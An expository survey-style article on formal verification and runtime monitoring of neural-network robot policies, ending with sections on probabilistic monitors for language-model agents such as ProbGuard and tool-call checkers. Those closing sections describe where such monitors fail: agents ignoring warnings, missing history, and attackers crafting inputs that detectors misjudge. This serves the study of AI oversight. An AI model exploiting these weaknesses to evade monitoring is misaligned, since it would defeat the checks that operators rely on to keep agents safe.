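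*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the splits from branch and bound and drops those that contributed little. In its small example, the changed network needs three bound computations instead of nine. On average, the method was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, with a maximum of 43 times. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) first examines the pieces most likely to contain a violation. It is faster than the 2023 method mainly when the changed network contains a violation, which helps engineers reject a bad update quickly.

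Reuse can also help when the network stays the same and only the query changes, as happens at every step of a runtime monitor. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of on and off ReLUs that an earlier search ruled out. This made related queries up to 1.9 times as fast.

Stored boxes don't always save time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the gain. Suppose a network has seven layers, the boxes are stored at the second, and creating and searching them adds 10 per cent to the work. A query that fits into a stored box skips the remaining five layers. If 80 per cent of queries fit, verification is about 1.9 times as fast as it would be without the boxes. If only 10 per cent fit, it is about 3 per cent slower.

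The share of queries that fit a stored box depends on which ReLUs are undecided in each query. A stored box has to leave undecided every ReLU that is undecided in any query it covers. If the undecided ReLUs differ greatly between queries, a box that covers many queries is too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore test a small sample of queries first and use stored boxes only where they are likely to help. This made verification 1.13 times as fast on average as an earlier reuse method.

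For systems that keep learning, an alternative is to verify a whole region of weights in advance. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) compute a region in which every network meets the specification. If training moves the weights out of this region, the program moves them back in, so no update needs a new proof, whatever data or training method produced it.

With the wall policy v = ReLU(ad − b), the robot stops b/a metres from the wall. One suitable region is a from 0.75 to 0.8 and b from 0.4 to 0.45, because b/a is at least 0.5 throughout it. The quantised weights above lie outside this region. An update to a = 0.84 and b = 0.44 also lies outside it, although the robot would stop at a safe 0.52 metres. The program would reduce a to 0.8, so the policy loses some harmless improvements.

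*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning and also handles states with several safe actions. If the proof uses interval propagation, the certified region is smaller for deep networks.

### Policies with a memory

A *recurrent* policy has a memory, or *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers that the network updates at each step and uses together with the next reading. The hidden state is therefore part of the input. If engineers verify the policy only with an empty memory, they may prove that it turns away from a wall, but it may still drive towards that wall after a minute in a corridor. Engineers can recognise a recurrent policy from its records, because the same reading sometimes leads to different actions.

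To check one decision, the monitor can read the current hidden state directly from the robot's computer. It needs a set of hidden states if it also allows for errors in earlier readings, or if it looks several steps ahead. A box around this set may contain hidden states that no sequence of readings could produce. Suppose one cell of the hidden state stores how far the last distance was above 1 metre, and another stores how far it was below. At least one is always zero. If the last distance was between 0.95 and 1.05 metres, each cell lies between 0 and 0.05, so the box includes the impossible case in which both are 0.05. If the policy would drive forward only in that case, the monitor raises a false alarm.

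One remedy is to copy the network once for each past step and verify the copies as one large network, so that the proof covers only memories that possible readings can produce. With 30 beams and 20 steps, this network has 600 inputs. The proof also requires a known starting memory. Engineers can guarantee this by clearing the memory every 20 steps, but at ten decisions a second the policy can then use only readings from the last 2 seconds.

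Few ready-made tools can verify recurrent policies. For single decisions, Marzari and colleagues' survey lists α,β-CROWN as able to handle recurrent networks, along with one method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. None of the multi-step methods it lists covers recurrent policies.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

A property can be true and still fail to prevent an accident. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a typical property for a robot with five lidar beams, with distances scaled from 0 to 1:

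X: x₀ and x₄ in [0.95, 1], x₁ and x₃ in [0.03, 0.08], x₂ in [0, 0.05]

Y: y₀ < y₁ and y₀ < y₂

The beam x₂ points ahead, and y₀ is the score for "forward". The limit of 0.05 comes from the robot's top speed, because even at that speed the robot can avoid a collision from any greater distance. The goal can be anywhere.

This property covers an obstacle ahead only if both outer beams are almost completely clear. In a corridor where they read 0.5, the robot could drive into the obstacle without violating the property. The property is also too strict, because it requires "forward" to have the lowest score. A policy that scores "left" at 5, "forward" at 3 and "right" at 1 turns left, which is safe, but still violates the property. The survey by Marzari and colleagues avoids this by requiring only that the higher of the two turning scores exceed the "forward" score.

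Writing enough rules by hand is difficult because engineers need to know the shapes and movements of the obstacles as well as the robot's size and speed. Earlier projects typically used only three to five general rules. For a walking robot with many joints, describing the dangerous inputs may be impossible.

The CROP method, from the same paper, instead builds properties from collisions during training, as in the experiments with the violation value. It forbids an action in a box that runs from x − ε to x for each input value x in the state before the collision. Two boxes for the same action stay separate if, for at least one input, one of the ranges lies in a danger zone such as 0 to 0.09 and the two ranges are more than 0.1 apart. This keeps a collision with something on the left separate from one in which the left side was clear. Otherwise, the method merges the two boxes, and each new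 range is the smallest that contains both old ones.

Merging reduces the number of properties, but the merged box can contain situations in which the forbidden action would have been harmless. The method also attributes each collision only to the last action. If the robot was already too close to the wall to avoid it, the real mistake was a few steps earlier. The boxes include the position of the goal, so it may take several collisions with the same obstacle before the properties cover it for all goals. CROP can learn only from accidents that happen in training, and it needs a simulator or a robot that can survive collisions.

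Rules about collisions don't ensure that the robot does its job. In his thesis, Marzari shows a robot that usually reaches its target but in one situation alternates between the same movements forever. It never hits anything, so a proof that it avoids collisions would be correct. When an obstacle appears and changes its sensor readings, the robot leaves the loop and reaches the target.

An accident after a "safe" verdict can reveal a missing rule. Engineers can look for such cases in advance by running the monitor on recordings of earlier collisions. If the monitor returns "safe" until impact, a rule is missing or one of the other assumptions has failed.

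### What each method relies on

Whatever the method, a "safe" verdict holds on the real system only if the method checks the right rule and, for a recurrent policy, accounts for the hidden state. The other conditions depend on the method. For example, random sampling runs the real network, so it automatically includes rounding errors if it uses the same hardware and number format as the real system.

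| Method | Rounding | Sensors | Motion | After a change of weights | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed bounds | bounds must allow for it | true state in the box | no model needed | use the new weights | result before the deadline |
| Random sampling | included | true state in the box | no model needed | use the new weights | samples distributed like the real inputs |
| Map with proofs | proofs must allow for it | true state in the box | no model needed | new map | whole noise box inside certified regions |
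| Map from samples | included | true state in the box | no model needed | new map | real inputs distributed like the samples |
| Look-ahead | bounds must allow for it | true state in the starting set | model and disturbance limits hold | use the new weights | fallback controller can recover |
| Local certificate check | bounds must allow for it | true state in the starting set | model and disturbance limits hold | check the limits on actions | every check finishes on time |
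| Calibrated prediction | included in the recordings | same errors as in the recordings | same conditions as in the recordings | new recordings | exchangeable runs |

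## Does this work for vision models, foundation models and language-model agents?

Current tools cannot verify these models in full. Many newer robots use *foundation models*, large networks trained on huge collections of text and images, which can follow a written instruction or find a red chair in a camera picture. Existing verifiers handle only networks far smaller than these.

Besides size, another difficulty is defining the property to verify. For a lidar, "an obstacle is ahead" means a certain distance is short. For a camera image, no short formula defines which pixels show an obstacle, because an obstacle can have any colour and shape and appear anywhere in the picture.

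Many foundation models also use *attention*, in which the network calculates how much weight each part of the input should give to every other part. To do this, it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input and applies a function called softmax, which divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. Marzari and colleagues point out that existing verifiers assume piecewise-linear operations, and these are not. Attention has no pattern of on and off units that a verifier could hold fixed. Its products are also hard to bound tightly. For example, if two numbers are always equal and range from −1 to 1, their product is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.

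### Bounding what a camera could show

A colour image of 100 × 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) explain in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight turn of the camera can change all of them, so a box around the image would have to be enormous to include the new view.

Suppose a dark pole tilts and moves from one pixel to the next. The first pixel's brightness is t and the second's is 1 − t, with t rising from 0 to 1. A box that contains all these pairs also contains a picture in which both pixels are bright and there is no pole. A controller that balances the pole would probably fail on that picture, so the monitor would raise a false alarm about an image the camera can never produce.

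Estornell and colleagues avoid this by keeping the connection to t. Engineers divide the scene into objects and specify how each one moves in the picture when the state changes. An existing program, DeepG, then bounds each pixel's brightness between two linear functions of the object's angle or position. The method then combines the objects into one picture, using the share of each pixel that an object covers. Finally, a modified version of CROWN carries the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to get the next set of states.

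The tests used six-layer controllers on three simulated systems: a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a two-link arm called Acrobot. The table shows how long it took to bound only the picture, using a computer with a powerful desktop graphics card.

| System | 10 × 10 pixels | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| Cart and pole | 2.48 s | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
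| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

Verifying even the smallest pendulum picture takes longer than a control interval of 0.1 seconds. But the time grows more slowly than the number of pixels, and it depends on how uncertain the state is. A runtime monitor with a precise estimate of the pendulum's angle might therefore take less time than the table shows.

The proof covers only pictures that the engineers' description of the scene can produce, which excludes shadows and passing people. Some other methods use a network that generates realistic images, but the images it generates may leave out pictures that the camera could take. Estornell and colleagues' method also requires the range of possible states, which a robot with only a camera cannot measure directly. They consider their method best suited to simulation.

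### Giving a small network the last word

If the robot also has a simpler sensor, engineers can let a small network that reads this sensor choose the action. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a framework that splits the policy into two parts. A large *controller* condenses the image and the instruction into 12 to 128 numbers, each from −1 to 1, called the *context*. A small *safety module*, with two layers of 32 units, receives the context together with readings such as 11 lidar distances and selects the action.

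A made-up safety module with one distance d and one context number z shows the idea. Suppose the score for turning exceeds the score for driving forward by

5 − 10d − 2z

At half a metre from a wall, this value is −2z, so whether the robot turns depends on the context z. At 20 centimetres or less, the value is at least 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the robot turns regardless of what the controller sends. The property therefore restricts the distance to a dangerous range and lets z take any value from −1 to 1, which means the controller itself doesn't have to be verified.

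The rest of the approach is verification-guided shielding, applied only to the safety module. Before deployment, ε-ProVe maps the module's certified regions. During operation, a shield checks actions only outside those regions.

Corsi and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings. In Playground, an agent moves around a square. In the indoor task, a wheeled robot avoids obstacles using either a custom controller or SmolVLA, a foundation model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. In the outdoor task, a four-legged robot must stay within a boundary.

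| Task | Certified volume | Offline time | Violations without → with shield | Success without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 0.74% |

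The shield removed all observed violations, but if each task had 300 test episodes (100 for each of three random seeds), the true violation rate could still be up to about 1 per cent. Corsi and colleagues describe the disruption as small, but SmolVLA's success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. Their theorem about lost reward does not help here, because its upper limit on the loss for this task is at least 44, while an episode can earn at most 1.

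### What the certificate covers

The certified volume is a poor guide to how well the safety module follows the rules. Indoors, a rule applies only if two or three neighbouring beams all read 20 centimetres or less, and the beams have a range of 3 metres. Such readings fill less than 1 per cent of the input range, so a module that always drove forward would be safe on more than 99 per cent of it. The certificate also allows violations in 0.5 per cent of the certified volume. For the custom controller, those violations could fill 0.39 per cent of the whole range, or about 40 per cent of the inputs to which any rule applies.

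Random sampling also can't establish that a rule holds for every context. In the custom version, three of the 12 context numbers identify one of three targets, so they take only a few combinations in normal operation. Uniform samples rarely land near those combinations. A verifier that computes guaranteed bounds would cover every context, and the safety module is small enough to be checked this way.

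The indoor rules have gaps. The beams are 18 degrees apart, which is about 6 centimetres at a distance of 20 centimetres, so a thin chair leg can block only one of them and no rule applies. The rules can also lead the robot into a dead end. Suppose it faces a flat wall 20 centimetres away. The middle beam reads 20 centimetres but its neighbours read 21, so the rules allow the robot to drive forward. One step takes it to about 14 centimetres, where the front-left beams rule out turning left, the front-right beams rule out turning right, and both rule out driving forward. The robot has no other actions, so the shield has none it can permit.

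### When the large part misdescribes the scene

If the controller mistakes a wall for an open door, its context will favour driving on. The safety module still receives the short lidar distances, so the certificate or the shield should prevent the collision, although the robot fails its task. In a similar case during a test on a real robot, a position tracker gave a wrong location, which disrupted the navigation, but the robot continued to avoid obstacles.

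This protection covers only dangers that the simple sensor can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. The rule depends on recognising the cup, so if the controller gets that wrong, the safety module cannot correct the error.

The real robot completed 11 of 18 runs with the shield and 11 of 18 without it. It collided in five runs without the shield and in none with it, though the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15 per cent. The certificate was weaker than in simulation because Corsi and colleagues used only 100 samples per box. They report 97.6 per cent confidence that violations fill at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume, but Wilks's formula gives only 39 per cent confidence for a single box.

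Processing the lidar data adds another risk. If a beam returns no valid reading, the program records 3 metres, so a failed measurement looks like open space. The program also averages the last three to five scans. If a person steps in front of the robot, one reading of 20 centimetres after four of 3 metres gives an average of 2.44 metres, so the rule does not yet apply.

### A small model of a language-model agent

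In a *language-model agent*, a language model decides which tools to use, such as a web search, a file editor or a robot's arm. Its inputs are mostly text, for which a box of sensor errors has no clear meaning. Some researchers therefore build a small model of the agent's behaviour from its logs instead of verifying the network itself. They assign each moment in the logs to one of a few states and count how often one state follows another. From these counts they estimate a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A *probabilistic model checker* then calculates the probability that the chain reaches an unsafe state.

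Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use the example of a household agent that must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes. Suppose its logs contain these steps:

| Current state | Next: cooking | Next: away | Next: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (in the kitchen) | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Away (stove on) | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The chance of staying safe for one step is 1 from "cooking" and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 from "away". For two steps from "away", it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86. Repeating the calculation for three steps gives 0.977 from "cooking" and 0.839 from "away". With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor lets the agent cook but intervenes as soon as it leaves the kitchen.

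The checker proves that the learned chain stays safe 83.9 per cent of the time, but the language-model agent may behave differently. Five unsafe steps in 50 are consistent with a true probability of anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent. The chain also does not record how long the agent has been away, so its estimated risk is the same after one minute as after nine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such missing history can make the estimates wrong, and that their statistical guarantee does not cover this error.

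### Where the states come from

The choice of states determines what the model can represent. In *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), developers define the states by hand. The program updates the model while the agent runs and regularly checks it with the model checker Storm. For an agent that repairs software, the program can estimate the chance of a successful fix or detect that the agent is stuck in a loop. The paper demonstrates the idea but does not measure how well the warnings work.

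*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to find the states from conditions that predict the agent's next tool, such as whether the agent has already written a file. In a test with 1,000 normal logs and 1,000 altered ones, the program detected runs of unusual length and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but raised many false alarms about the ratios. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to choose the states.

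Events that never occur in the logs are a problem for all such models. TriCEGAR treats them as impossible. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that engineers consider possible, so if none of the 50 steps from "away" had been unsafe, the estimated chance of an unsafe step would be 1 in 53.

Developers can also test whether a chain fits the logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain to half of the logs and uses it to predict what percentage of runs in the other half succeed within a given number of steps. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points across seven controlled collections of logs. The method has not been tried yet on raw logs from widely used agent benchmarks.

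### How well the warnings work

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The monitor gave a warning when the estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, the lowest acceptable value. It then either stopped the agent or added a description of the risk to the agent's prompt.

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
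|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but mainly by ending most tasks. Task completion fell by 49 percentage points and unsafe behaviour by 38. Warning the agent was a better compromise, but the language model can ignore warnings, so they are not a fallback controller in the usual sense. As with calibrated prediction, intervening also changes the runs, so the old logs may no longer represent them.

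ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state in advance and look it up during operation, because the chain stays fixed. The lookup took less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states, while model checking took about 430 milliseconds per decision.

The probabilities are much less certain than they look, because Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that limiting the error to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. Even then, the true probability could be 0.8 when the estimate is 0.9.

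### Checking the tool call instead

A monitor that checks each tool call before it runs, much as FEARL checks the final action, doesn't need to predict the agent's behavior. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor like this for rules such as "do not send confidential data outside the company". The monitor tracks which data a call depends on and calculates an upper bound on the probability that the call breaks the rule.

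Suppose a call uses two messages, and a detector gives one a 45 per cent chance of being confidential and the other a 25 per cent chance. A monitor that checks each message separately against a 50 per cent limit allows the call. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor blocks it, because the chance that at least one message is confidential could be as high as 70 per cent. This upper bound holds however the detector's errors are related. An exact calculation would take too long for complicated cases, so the monitor uses a faster one that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

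This guarantee requires correct error rates for the detectors, but not a model of the agent. Engineers can measure the error rates on test data, but an attacker might write a message that a detector is especially likely to misjudge. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot do this and leave testing the assumption to later work.
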